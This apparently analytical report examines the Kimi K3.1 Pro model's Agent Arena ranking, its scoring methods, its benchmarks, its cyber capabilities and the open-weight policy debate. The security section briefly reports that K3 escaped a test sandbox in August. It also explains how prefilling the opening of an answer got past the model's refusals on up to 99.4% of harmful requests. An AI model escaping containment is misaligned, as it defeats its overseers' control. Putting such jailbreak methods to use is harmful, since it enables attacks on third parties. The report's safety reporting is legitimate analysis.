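Arena's help pages list the new signals but give no reason for dropping the fifth. In June, Arena planned to retire signals that were no longer relevant. Perhaps most current models now call tools correctly enough that the fifth signal had stopped distinguishing between them.

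Removing the tool hallucination signal can change a model's score even if its behaviour stayed the same, because each of the four remaining signals now makes up 25% of the score instead of 20%. A model with +10 on those four signals and −10 on tool hallucination would score +6 under the old method and +10 under the new one. Users' reactions also count for more, because they determine three of the four signals instead of three of five.

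The plain average counts a point on every signal equally, so signals on which models differ widely affect the ranking more, whether or not they matter more to users. For a reader who mainly needs reliable command-line work, the bash column is more useful than the overall rank.

The help pages also mix old and new definitions. Their list of signals counts a bash command as a failure if the model caused the error, but the Q&A further down still describes the older measure, the number of retries after a failure. The Q&A also uses the older definition of steerability. The changelog is a better guide to both.

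### Real work, but not everyone's work

The method's main advantage over a fixed benchmark is that it uses real tasks. A benchmark's questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to them. Arena's users keep bringing new tasks, including messy ones that take many turns, so developers can't prepare for each one.

These users are not a random sample of people who need an agent, because they have chosen a site that records their sessions and doesn't tell them which model they are using. A bank, for example, is unlikely to upload its customers' files there. In the June week, chitchat made up about 7% of tasks and creative writing another 5%, and performance on either is weak evidence of whether a model can maintain a company's software. Arena added separate categories of work in August, which are more useful than the overall ranking to someone with a particular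 job in mind.

Feedback is also incomplete, because many people will take their files and leave without clicking anything. Suppose two models each satisfy 60 of 100 users, and half of the satisfied users click approve. Half of the first model's 40 disappointed users click disapprove, but only a quarter of the second model's do, because more of them give up and close the page. Counting only sessions with clicks gives success rates of 60% and 75%, even though both models satisfied the same share of users. Random assignment can't correct this, because the difference arises after Arena assigns the model. Counting silent sessions as failures would remove the gap in this example, but would penalise a model whose satisfied users tend to leave without clicking.

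Users can also approve work that is not finished. Arena found that when a request had several explicit parts, the agent covered every part in 58% of cases, left something incomplete in 34%, and silently dropped a part in 8%. A user who doesn't notice the missing part may well click approve. Arena measures false claims of completion in its separate Alignment Index, which it launched on 8 October with 27 models and 90,000 sessions, but it doesn't include the result in the agent ranking.

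### What AI judges get wrong

Arena has confirmed that it uses an AI judge for bash failures. It presumably uses one for praise and complaints too, because people could hardly read the messages from more than 100,000 sessions a week.

A judge that makes the same errors for every model would mostly shrink the differences between their scores, but the ranking could be wrong if the errors depend on how a model works. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three AI judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of sessions, but only 18–48% in the longest third. Length may not have been the cause, since long sessions differ in other ways too.

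This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge correctly marks 90% of successes in short sessions and 50% in long ones, and never marks a failure as a success. One model succeeds in 60% of its tasks, with half of those successes in long sessions, and the judge gives it a score of 42%. Another succeeds in 50% of its tasks, all in short sessions, and scores 45%.

Correcting every model's score by the judge's average error rate doesn't solve the problem. In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that this correction never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Having people label a random sample of sessions worked much better and kept the average error in every agent's success rate below 0.3 percentage points.

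Arena's bash judge has an easier job than those judges because it assesses one command at a time. Its error rate could still differ between models that write short commands and models that write long scripts. Arena describes the judge as more accurate than the old rules, but the changelog entry doesn't include an error rate or name the judge, which matters because a judge may favour models like itself. Arena's research, published on 30 September, found that AI judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did. That study covered choices between responses, so it is only indirect evidence about bash errors.

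### How grading errors have reordered other leaderboards

Three mistakes and one announced correction on other agent leaderboards show how much the scoring software can matter. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited two well-maintained boards from their published records, without running any agents. One of them, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), tests agents on airline customer service. A general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one there by 13 points on the tasks that required looking up or changing a booking.

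The grader caused that gap because it ran only when a conversation ended in a particular way, and the general agent often ended its conversations differently. Only 51% of the general agent's attempts reached the grader, compared with 98% for the specialised agent, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded those too, the general agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap closed. Agent Arena grades models partly by users' clicks and comments, and a model's behaviour can affect whether users leave any.

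Liu also found that HAL had counted some model calls twice when calculating costs. This doubled the reported token use in 70 of 134 runs but left 46 correct, which distorted comparisons between agents. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings within five weeks, but had not replaced the published numbers by early November.

On the other board, τ²-bench, even a proper correction changed the ranking. Its maintainers fixed their grading software and announced the change, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth without being rerun. When Liu regraded four sets of telecom results, a separate fault made them fall by 59 to 82 points, and the software still printed the scores as if they were valid.

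These cases show why a new definition, such as the one for bash reliability, needs a table of scores before and after the change. Arena reported that many models had shifted. The cases don't show that Agent Arena contains the same errors.

Small gaps between neighbouring agents deserve little weight even when the grader works as intended. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where neighbouring agents are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's apparently correct repairs. Correcting the results reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but deleting the same share of successes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of these neighbours was mostly noise. Dong and colleagues recommend grouping agents into tiers that can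 be distinguished with the data.

Agent Arena has far more data than SWE-bench, but the gaps between its scores can be just as small. The top three entries on 13 August scored 12.19%, 12.01% and 11.95%. The board then had about 1.8 million sessions, or 36,600 per model on average. Even if every session produced a usable outcome, a single signal near 50% would have a confidence interval of about half a point either way. Averaging several signals narrows the interval, and missing feedback widens it. First and third place were only 0.24 points apart, so they may well have been tied.

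### One agent set-up for every model

A model's results also depend on its harness. Arena's formula can account for random changes to the harness, but Arena varied only the orchestrator for the June leaderboard, so the score describes each model inside Arena's own system. In a separate test of 21 combinations of models and harnesses for coding, Arena found that the choice of harness could change the cost considerably, even when success rates were similar. A company with its own harness should repeat the comparison there, at least for the two or three models it is seriously considering.

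A company also can't use the ranking to decide which of an agent's actions a person should check. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that randomising whole sessions doesn't fully answer that question. Its experiments instead randomised decisions within a session. In a simulated shop, for example, each proposed tool call had an even chance of being reviewed before the agent carried it out. Reviews helped with several kinds of order handling, but in another test their effect varied with the task and the agent. Two models with the same Agent Arena score could need supervision at different points.

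### Arena's interests and what outsiders can check

Arena sells evaluations to companies that develop models, so some of its customers have a stake in its rankings. It also promotes its own service, Max, which chooses a model for each request. Max joined Agent Arena on 12 October, and Arena advertised it as matching the best models there at 37% lower cost. These interests give outsiders a good reason to want data they can check, though they are not evidence that Arena has favoured anyone.

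In 2025, critics of Arena's chat leaderboard alleged that Arena had an unstated policy of letting selected developers test models before release. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it published results only for publicly available models. Testing before release can still help a developer that tries several versions and launches the one with the highest score, because part of that score may be luck. The advantage should shrink as the released model collects new sessions.

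Arena publishes the formula, the definitions of its signals, the number of sessions and a dated record of changes. In April it released the history of its leaderboards on Hugging Face. Arena said the collection covered ten leaderboards, which did not include Agent Arena because it only opened in June. After each of the two redefinitions in the autumn, Arena promised to add recalculated scores to its public datasets. These would show how much each change affected the models' scores, but not whether the underlying judgments were right.

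Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the released data and ranking code. That policy dates from 30 April, before Agent Arena existed. The ranking code it refers to was written for leaderboards based on votes between two answers, and Agent Arena calculates its ranking differently.

Whole sessions can contain users' private files and messages, so Arena has good reason not to publish them. It could instead release one row per session, giving the date, the assigned model, the probability of that assignment, any switch to another model, and the outcome on each signal, with missing outcomes marked. Outsiders could then recalculate the ranking and see how much feedback each model received. To check the AI judge, they would also need its error rates for each model on a random sample that people had labelled.

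## What first place among open-weight models shows

When Moonshot published the weights in early November, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena and 13th among all models. It was clearly ahead of K3, but its lead over other open-weight models may have been too small to distinguish from chance, and the best closed models were far ahead of it.

### The score and its parts

凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜* (2026), a news report from the morning after the upload, reports a net improvement of +5.1% for K3.1 Pro and +0.9% for K3, both at maximum reasoning effort. K3.1 Pro also led the open-weight models in Arena's work, coding and chat categories. Its score comes from more than 17,500 sessions, which must be K3.1 Pro's own because the whole board already had about 1.8 million in August.

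The report gives K3.1 Pro's results on four signals, but Agent Arena averaged five at the time. If the headline is a plain average, the missing signal follows from the others:

```
five signals at an average of 5.1:   5 × 5.1                = 25.5
the four published signals:          7.9 + 7.7 + 6.5 + 3.9  = 26.0
tool hallucination:                  25.5 − 26.0            = −0.5
```

The −0.5 is inferred from rounded published figures, so the actual value could be anywhere from about −1 to just below zero. K3.1 Pro apparently called nonexistent tools or garbled their names about as often as the average model.

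| Signal | K3 | K3.1 Pro | K3.1 Pro's rank among open models | Share of the 4.2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash reliability | −4.5 | +7.9 | 1st | 2.5 |
| Praise versus complaint | +1.3 | +7.7 | not reported | 1.3 |
| Confirmed success | +3.8 | +3.9 | 4th | 0.02 |
| Steerability | not reported | +6.5 | 1st | 0.4, together with tool hallucination |
| Tool hallucination | not reported | about −0.5 (inferred) | not reported | see steerability |

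More than half of the gain over K3 comes from bash reliability, which depends on an AI judge. The other four signals average about +4.4 for K3.1 Pro and +2.3 for K3, so without bash reliability K3.1 Pro would still be ahead, but by half as much.

Confirmed success, the signal closest to what most users want to know (whether the agent finished the job), hardly changed between K3 and K3.1 Pro. A score of +3.9 means about four more approvals per 100 rated tasks than the average model gets, and K3 had already reached that level. Users praised K3.1 Pro more and it made fewer mistakes at the command line, so perhaps it reached the same results with less trouble along the way. There may also be a real gain of a point or two that the data can't show, because many users never click either button.

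Three other open-weight models scored higher on confirmed success. Someone who cares only about that signal would have a different leader.

### How firm the lead is

The closest known rival is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in a revised version dated 17 October. Arena listed that model at +5.13% on 20 October, with a median cost of $0.19 per task, when K3.1 Pro was not yet on the leaderboard. Two weeks later, K3.1 Pro took first place among open-weight models with +5.1%, slightly less than the DeepSeek model's October score.

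The two figures come from different leaderboards, but correcting for that changes little. Adding a model with K3.1 Pro's score to a leaderboard of about 80 models lowers the other models' scores by less than 0.1 points. DeepSeek's +5.13% would become about +5.07%, which leaves the two figures practically tied.

DeepSeek's score probably moved for other reasons as well. According to Arena's changelog, the revised model joined the leaderboard only on 19 October, so its score on 20 October may well have been based on few sessions. Since K3.1 Pro was first in November, DeepSeek's score must have been about +5.1% or lower by then. Neither 凤凰网 nor 问舟 reports the runner-up's score or a confidence interval for K3.1 Pro.

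A rough interval can be calculated from the number of sessions. For a signal with a yes-or-no outcome and a success rate near 50%, the 95% interval is:

```
every session yields an outcome:   1.96 × √(0.25 / 17,500) = 0.0074, or ±0.7 points
one session in ten does:           1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,750)  = 0.0234, or ±2.3 points
```

The number of usable sessions differs by signal. Many sessions contain no clicks or explicit praise, but any session in which the model ran a command can be used to measure bash reliability. If that happened in 41% of K3.1 Pro's sessions, the rate Arena (2026) found in June, about 7,200 of them would count toward bash reliability.

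Averaging five signals narrows the interval if they vary independently. With feedback from one session in ten, it would shrink from ±2.3 points to about ±1.0. Averaging helps much less if sessions that go badly on one signal tend to go badly on all of them. A comparison of two models also has to allow for the uncertainty in both. If DeepSeek's model had as many sessions as K3.1 Pro, a lead of less than 1.5 points could easily be chance with feedback this sparse, and so could a lead of up to 3.3 points if the signals move together. Even with feedback from every session, the lead would have to be at least half a point to be distinguishable from chance.

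K3.1 Pro's 4.2-point lead over K3 exceeds all of these thresholds, so its improvement over K3 is much better established than its first place among open-weight models.

For a buyer, the price difference may matter more than the ranking. DeepSeek's API is cheaper than Moonshot's, and $0.19 per task is very little for an agent. K3.1 Pro's cost per task on Agent Arena is not known. Artificial Analysis paid $2.11 per task to run K3.1 Pro on its own tests, but those tasks are different, so the two amounts can't be used to work out how much more K3.1 Pro would cost for the same work.

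### The twelve entries above it

K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked open-weight model, so all 12 entries above it were closed models. Those entries may represent fewer than 12 models, because Arena lists some models separately at different effort levels. In August, for example, Arena listed Claude Opus 5 in both first and third place.

K3.1 Pro scored well below the top models. On 20 October Claude Opus 5.5 stood at +20.35% and GPT-6 Astra at +15.15%. Both were expensive, at $6.17 and $4.12 per task. But GPT-6.1 Sol scored +13.72% at $0.75 per task, and Willison notes that OpenAI charges the same per token for it as Moonshot does for K3.1 Pro. On this evidence, a company that doesn't need the weights could get considerably better agent work at the same token price.

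### Why K3's score fell from +9.75% to +0.9%

K3 was also first among open-weight models when it joined Agent Arena in July. *Kimi K3 (Max) Claims Top Spot Among Open-Weight Models*, a short item that looks machine-written, gives its July score as +9.75%. By early November, K3's score had fallen to +0.9%. Moonshot's new model is not worse than its old one, even though K3.1 Pro's +5.1% is lower than K3's July score.

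Part of the fall comes from stronger competition, which raised the average. Arena added more than 35 entries between K3's arrival and K3.1 Pro's, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

However, new models alone are unlikely to explain a drop of almost nine points. If the board doubled from 40 to 80 models, the 40 new ones would have to average about +8.9% on the larger board to lower K3's score by 8.85 points on their own. But only 12 entries, new or old, were above +5.1% in November. Even if all 12 were new and the other 28 new models had tied with K3.1 Pro, those 12 would have had to average nearly +18%, and only Opus 5.5 is known to have scored higher than that. Arena may also have retired some weak older models, which would have raised the average further, but probably not by enough.

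The new definitions of steerability and the bash signal probably account for much of the rest. K3 ranked only 13th among open models on bash reliability. A model that lost 10 points on each signal when Arena redefined them would lose four points overall. The new steerability measure would also tend to widen the gap between K3 and the newest frontier models, which need fewer corrections.

GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, evidently lost ground too. It scored +6.74% on 13 August, but no open-weight model was above +5.1% in early November, so if it was still on the leaderboard, it had lost at least 1.6 points. The right comparison is between the November scores of K3 and K3.1 Pro, which were measured with the same signals against the same average.

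### What Arena tested

K3.1 Pro joined the leaderboard on 24 October, eleven days before anyone outside Moonshot and its partners could download the weights. Within hours of the upload, news reports gave the total of 17,500 sessions, so nearly all of those sessions must have used the model as Moonshot hosted it. The same weights should perform about as well elsewhere with the right settings, but the ranking isn't evidence of how well a compressed copy or one with a faulty chat template performs.

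The result also covers only maximum effort, so a company that runs the model at low or medium effort to save time can't assume that it would still rank first. 新智元's launch report, *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！*, describes results at all three effort levels on a different kind of test, Terminal-Bench. Each result was on the frontier of performance against cost per task, meaning that no model in the comparison did better for less.

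### Terminal-Bench 4.0 and other tests

The command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 have limited resources and strict tests of the result. Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark itself and got 67.2% for K3.1 Pro. According to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), this was the highest score Artificial Analysis had measured for any model at the time.

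These results agree well. The 1.5-point difference is no reason to suspect either tester, since even a benchmark with 500 tasks would have a margin of error of about four points either way at scores like these. For the same reason, the results don't settle whether K3.1 Pro or Opus 5.5 is better at this kind of work.

The comparison with K3 is more striking. Franzen lists Artificial Analysis's results for both models:

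| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks, Elo rating) | 1,534 | 1,846 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |

The model improved a lot on tasks that take many steps with tools, but only a little on those that mainly require knowing or working out an answer. This fits the rise in its bash reliability on Agent Arena, which uses different tasks and scoring. Together, these results are good evidence that Moonshot's extra training made the model much more dependable at a command line.

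The jump from 13% to 67% probably exaggerates the change in ability. A strict test gives no credit for work that is nearly right or unfinished when time runs out, so fixing a few common faults can turn many failures into passes. K3.1 Pro scored only about five points higher than K3 on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks.

On the usual Elo scale, K3.1 Pro's 312-point lead over K3 on GDPval-AA means graders would prefer its work to K3's about 86% of the time. It trailed Opus 5.5 by 20 points on the same benchmark, which is close to an even split.

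Moonshot's comparison with other developers' models includes several tests on which K3.1 Pro did poorly:

| Test | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (extended coding) | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSWE | 75.5 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| Program Bench | 31.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 29.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 15.7 |
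| Agents' Last Exam | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 37.7 |
| BenchCAD with tools (3D reconstruction) | 92.7 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 81.6 |

K3.1 Pro beats DeepSeek's model on nearly every test in Moonshot's table, often by a wide margin. It leads by 100 points on GDPval-AA, so graders would prefer its work about 64% of the time. If DeepSeek's October score on Agent Arena was about right, users noticed a much smaller difference than these tests suggest. For long command-line tasks, the benchmarks are a better reason to choose K3.1 Pro over DeepSeek than its first place on Agent Arena.

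K3.1 Pro is level with Opus 5.5 on the ordinary terminal tasks in the main Terminal-Bench but 25 points behind on the scientific version, which is a reason not to generalise from the main benchmark. A laboratory that wants an agent for its data analysis should test the model on that work first.

Franzen points out that Moonshot's table combines the company's own tests with scores reported elsewhere, and that the agent software and conditions differed. The scores therefore don't come from one controlled trial. The column headings for the Claude and GPT models say "w/ fallback", which presumably means that another model answered when a safeguard blocked a request. This could have lowered some of their scores. Moonshot's GDPval-AA figure for K3.1 Pro is the same 1,846 that Artificial Analysis published, so it isn't a second measurement.

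Tests with similar names can also differ. On GDP.pdf, a test of reading documents, K3.1 Pro scores 85.7 in Moonshot's table, where the model could use Python, and 31% in Artificial Analysis's results. K3.1 Pro is ahead of Opus 5.5 in both, but one tester's scores can't be meaningfully compared with the other's.

字母榜's headline claim that K3.1 Pro thrashed GPT-6 Astra is fair for Terminal-Bench 4.0 but not for agent work in general, since Astra was about 10 points ahead on Agent Arena and 30 points ahead on scientific terminal tasks. K3.1 Pro may rank lower on Agent Arena partly because users have to wait for it. At maximum effort it writes a great deal at a slightly below-average speed, and a benchmark that scores only the result doesn't count the wait. Arena's users also bring many tasks that are nothing like those in benchmarks.

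### Three points behind the best closed model, or twelve

Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 on its Intelligence Index at launch, three points behind Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon each had 53. According to 新智元, Artificial Analysis thought releasing the weights would cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to three.

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave quite different figures, putting K3.1 Pro at about 46 to 47 on the same index, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models.

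The most likely explanation for the lower score is a new version of the index. The launch score was calculated on version 4.3.2, which combines ten tests. An earlier version change lowered K3's score from 57.1 to 44, and a similar change could easily lower K3.1 Pro's from 55 to 46 or 47.

A harder index would normally lower the closed models' scores as well, so it doesn't fully explain the wider gap. The leaders scored roughly 57 to 59 by EconoTimes' figures, about the same as Opus 5.5 in October. Either the change lowered K3.1 Pro's score much more than the leaders', or newer closed models had moved ahead of Opus 5.5, or both.

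EconoTimes may also have made a mistake. The score it gives K3.1 Pro is almost exactly that of the previous best open-weight model, which scored 46, 12 points behind Opus 5.5's 58. The article also says that K3.1 Pro "at times ranked fourth overall", which matches its launch score of 55. The three-point gap is well documented for October, but the December gap needs checking against Artificial Analysis's current table.

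The same article cites the Progress Index, which tracks how capabilities advance across model releases. By that measure, K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an American closed model, while Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5. EconoTimes doesn't name the American model that K3.1 Pro matched or say whether the count ends at the hosted launch or the release of the weights. If it ends at the launch, people who need to download the model had to wait another 12 days.

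### The allegation about paid influencers

Franzen reported on 24 October that K3.1 Pro was the subject of an "alleged paid influencer scandal" on the social network X. The allegation is presumably that people promoted the model without disclosing that they were paid. No public reply from Moonshot is known.

Paid posts would have had little direct effect on the results above, because Agent Arena's users don't know which model they are using and Artificial Analysis runs its own tests. The allegation matters more for the demonstrations that spread on X after the launch. 字母榜, for example, reproduces several users' side-by-side comparisons of 3D scenes made with K3.1 Pro and its rivals. Nothing suggests that anyone paid those users, but a few chosen examples are weak evidence even from someone with no stake in the result.

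### The latest standing on Agent Arena

In early November, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall. Arena has since replaced the five-signal score with the Agent Arena Index, and newer models have come out, including Amazon's open-weight Ergo on 1 December. No later score or rank for K3.1 Pro has been found.

The index leaves out tool hallucination, which was K3.1 Pro's weakest signal. If its other four scores had stayed the same, K3.1 Pro's average would have risen from +5.1% to +6.5% on the day of the change. Other models' averages would have changed too, so a higher average on the new index doesn't necessarily mean a higher rank.

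## Security risks and government responses

Moonshot removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training, but the released model still solved 81% of the tasks in the company's own test of its ability to exploit software flaws. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, got past the model's refusals with a few lines of text. The United States has no general ban on using the model, and China's draft export controls are unlikely to affect copies that people have already downloaded.

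### What Moonshot can no longer control

Moonshot can watch for misuse and correct a fault for everyone at once in its own apps and API, but not on other people's machines. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that also publishing the training data and code would make no difference to this loss of control.

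If Moonshot found a dangerous fault in K3.1 Pro, it could replace the files on Hugging Face, but people with the old files would keep them unless they chose to download the new ones. Compressed and fine-tuned versions would keep the fault until their makers rebuilt them from the new files. An attacker would have no reason to install a fix that makes the model refuse more requests.

The main obstacle to private misuse is the cost of hardware. Running the model on 32 rented H100s, at July's price of $64 an hour, is expensive for a curious individual but affordable for an organised criminal group.

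### What Moonshot removed, and how much it mattered

Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training scaled up. According to Maier, the company traced this to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier writes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, but the security tasks suggest that some of the training was fairly direct. Moonshot removed the security content from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

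It measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It then has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution, which means making the program run whatever commands the attacker wants, with the software's defences switched on. Constantin lists four results:

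| Model | Tasks solved | Number, if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is an inference. All four percentages are whole multiples of 1/21, so the test probably has 21 tasks, or possibly a multiple of 21.

The cuts lowered the score by about a tenth. If the test has 21 tasks, that is a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance. The rise from K3's 7 tasks to the released model's 17 is much less likely to be chance. If the scores are taken at face value, the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

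There are good reasons to expect a small effect. Moonshot did not repeat pre-training, so the model kept whatever K3 had learned about security at that stage. Writing an exploit also depends on reading code, finding errors and trying again after a failure, all skills Moonshot wanted to improve for ordinary programming. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model on security material, though fine-tuning a model of this size is expensive.

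Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing a comparison that makes its own precaution look weak. Few developers publish results both with and without a precaution, and Maier suggests asking others to do so.

### What independent testers found

No government institute is known to have published an evaluation of K3.1 Pro by early December. The only known test by an independent safety group is FAR.AI's, which Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) describe in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The weights were uploaded twelve days after the model launched, and the paper appeared five days after the upload, on 9 November, too late to provide a warning before the release.

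When the testers asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. It gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests when they started its answer for it with the same short text each time.

Giving a language model a prewritten opening to its answer can bypass a refusal because the model chooses each token based on all the preceding text, including its own answer so far. Refusals usually come in the first few words, so an answer that begins by agreeing tends to continue that way. A host can reject requests that include a prewritten opening or check the output with a separate filter, but someone running the weights privately can leave out both protections.

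The 99.4% figure measures how readily the model helps. It is weaker evidence of how much that help would achieve, because the model's answers can be wrong, or useless to someone without a laboratory.

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models, did test K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released K3's weights. One of the tests, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The score gives credit for intermediate steps, and K3 never reached arbitrary code execution. The strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

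The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result shows more danger to small, poorly defended networks than to a well-run bank.

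Moonshot's own test counts only arbitrary code execution, which K3 achieved on a third of the tasks there but on none in ExploitBench. Moonshot's test is evidently easier for K3, perhaps because of the hints or the choice of software. K3.1 Pro's 81% score on that test is therefore not an estimate of how often it would break into Chrome.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits in the government tests. K3.1 Pro's 0.3% looks much better, but that figure comes from a different set of requests. An agent given a known flaw and a program to test may treat the job as ordinary security work.

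A model can also cause trouble without a malicious user, as K3 did in August when it got out of a test sandbox. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points organisations that want to use K3 as an agent to guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The guidance recommends that, before connecting an agent to real data, organisations decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. They should also give it only the access its task requires. The same advice makes sense for K3.1 Pro, since Moonshot can't switch off a private copy that misbehaves.

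### The case for releasing the weights

Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that seldom get a security review. A bank could check its private source code in-house without depending on a few American developers to decide who gets access to a capable model. Saxe objects in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that Anthropic's restrictions on its Mythos model kept defenders from using a system that runs on closely monitored servers.

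Another benefit of open weights is that outsiders can study the model. The two government institutes could run only selected tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. UK AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were available.

Comparable models were also already public. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the cybersecurity newsletter Risky Biz, had argued that free models were extremely useful for orchestrating attacks. DeepSeek's open model scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro by Moonshot's own figures, so withholding K3.1 Pro would not have denied attackers much help in writing exploits.

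*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a post on the blog Interconnects (not Interconnected), recalls similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, both of which passed. It argues that the delay of 6 to 18 months before open models reproduce a closed model's abilities is a blessing, because defenders can use the closed model to find and repair flaws in the meantime.

### The case against

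The delay may be getting shorter. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, an American AI developer reported in September that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. American developers compete with Zhipu and have an interest in issuing such warnings, but the US standards agency NIST also called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date.

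Five months is a short time for a hospital or a water company that replaces its software every few years. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu withheld GLM-5.3's weights at launch over cybersecurity risk but planned to publish them about two weeks later.

Weak safeguards are a further risk. The committee's report estimates that removing them from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Removal might cost more for K3.1 Pro, which has almost four times as many parameters, but FAR.AI got past the safeguards without retraining the model.

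Attackers may not need their own hardware either. Saxe expects an underground market in hosted open models, like the existing markets in malware and stolen passwords. The committee sees an early warning in South Korea, where several large banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within days of each other in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open models, but an attacker might have succeeded with a different model or none.

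Moonshot responds that its release principle is to aim not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This comparison leaves out the closed models' monitoring and filters. The institutes could measure the American models' full ability only with these turned off. An equally capable model without them gives unsupervised users capabilities they did not have before.

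Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes some of its own models, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that staying behind the dangerous frontier is important but not enough. It recommends widening access in stages, as the evidence supports each one. When it assessed its Inkling models, it mainly considered how much risk they would add to that from existing open models.

For writing exploits, K3.1 Pro probably adds little risk over DeepSeek's model, though the evidence is a single short test that Moonshot ran itself. Long attacks on networks are more worrying. They consist largely of command-line work, which K3.1 Pro does far more reliably than K3, and K3 already got about halfway through the institutes' simulated attack. Testing K3.1 Pro on the same network would provide better evidence about this risk than any score Moonshot has published.

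The argument that similar models are already available can also miss cumulative increases in risk. If each developer compares its release only with the previous one, many small steps can add up to a large increase in what anyone can do.

### The White House accusations

In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules to build K3. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports his claim that the company acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand. The United States bars sales of these chips to Chinese companies. Kratsios also said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to train K3 and switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

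Moonshot denied the claims. According to Outlook Business, the company told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the architecture. K3's design does contain such changes, but they don't rule out distillation and are unrelated to where the chips came from. Kratsios made the accusations in a social media post, and the evidence behind them is not public.

K3.1 Pro inherits this dispute because Moonshot built it from K3. No known ruling makes it unlawful to possess or run either model.

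### What the United States has done since

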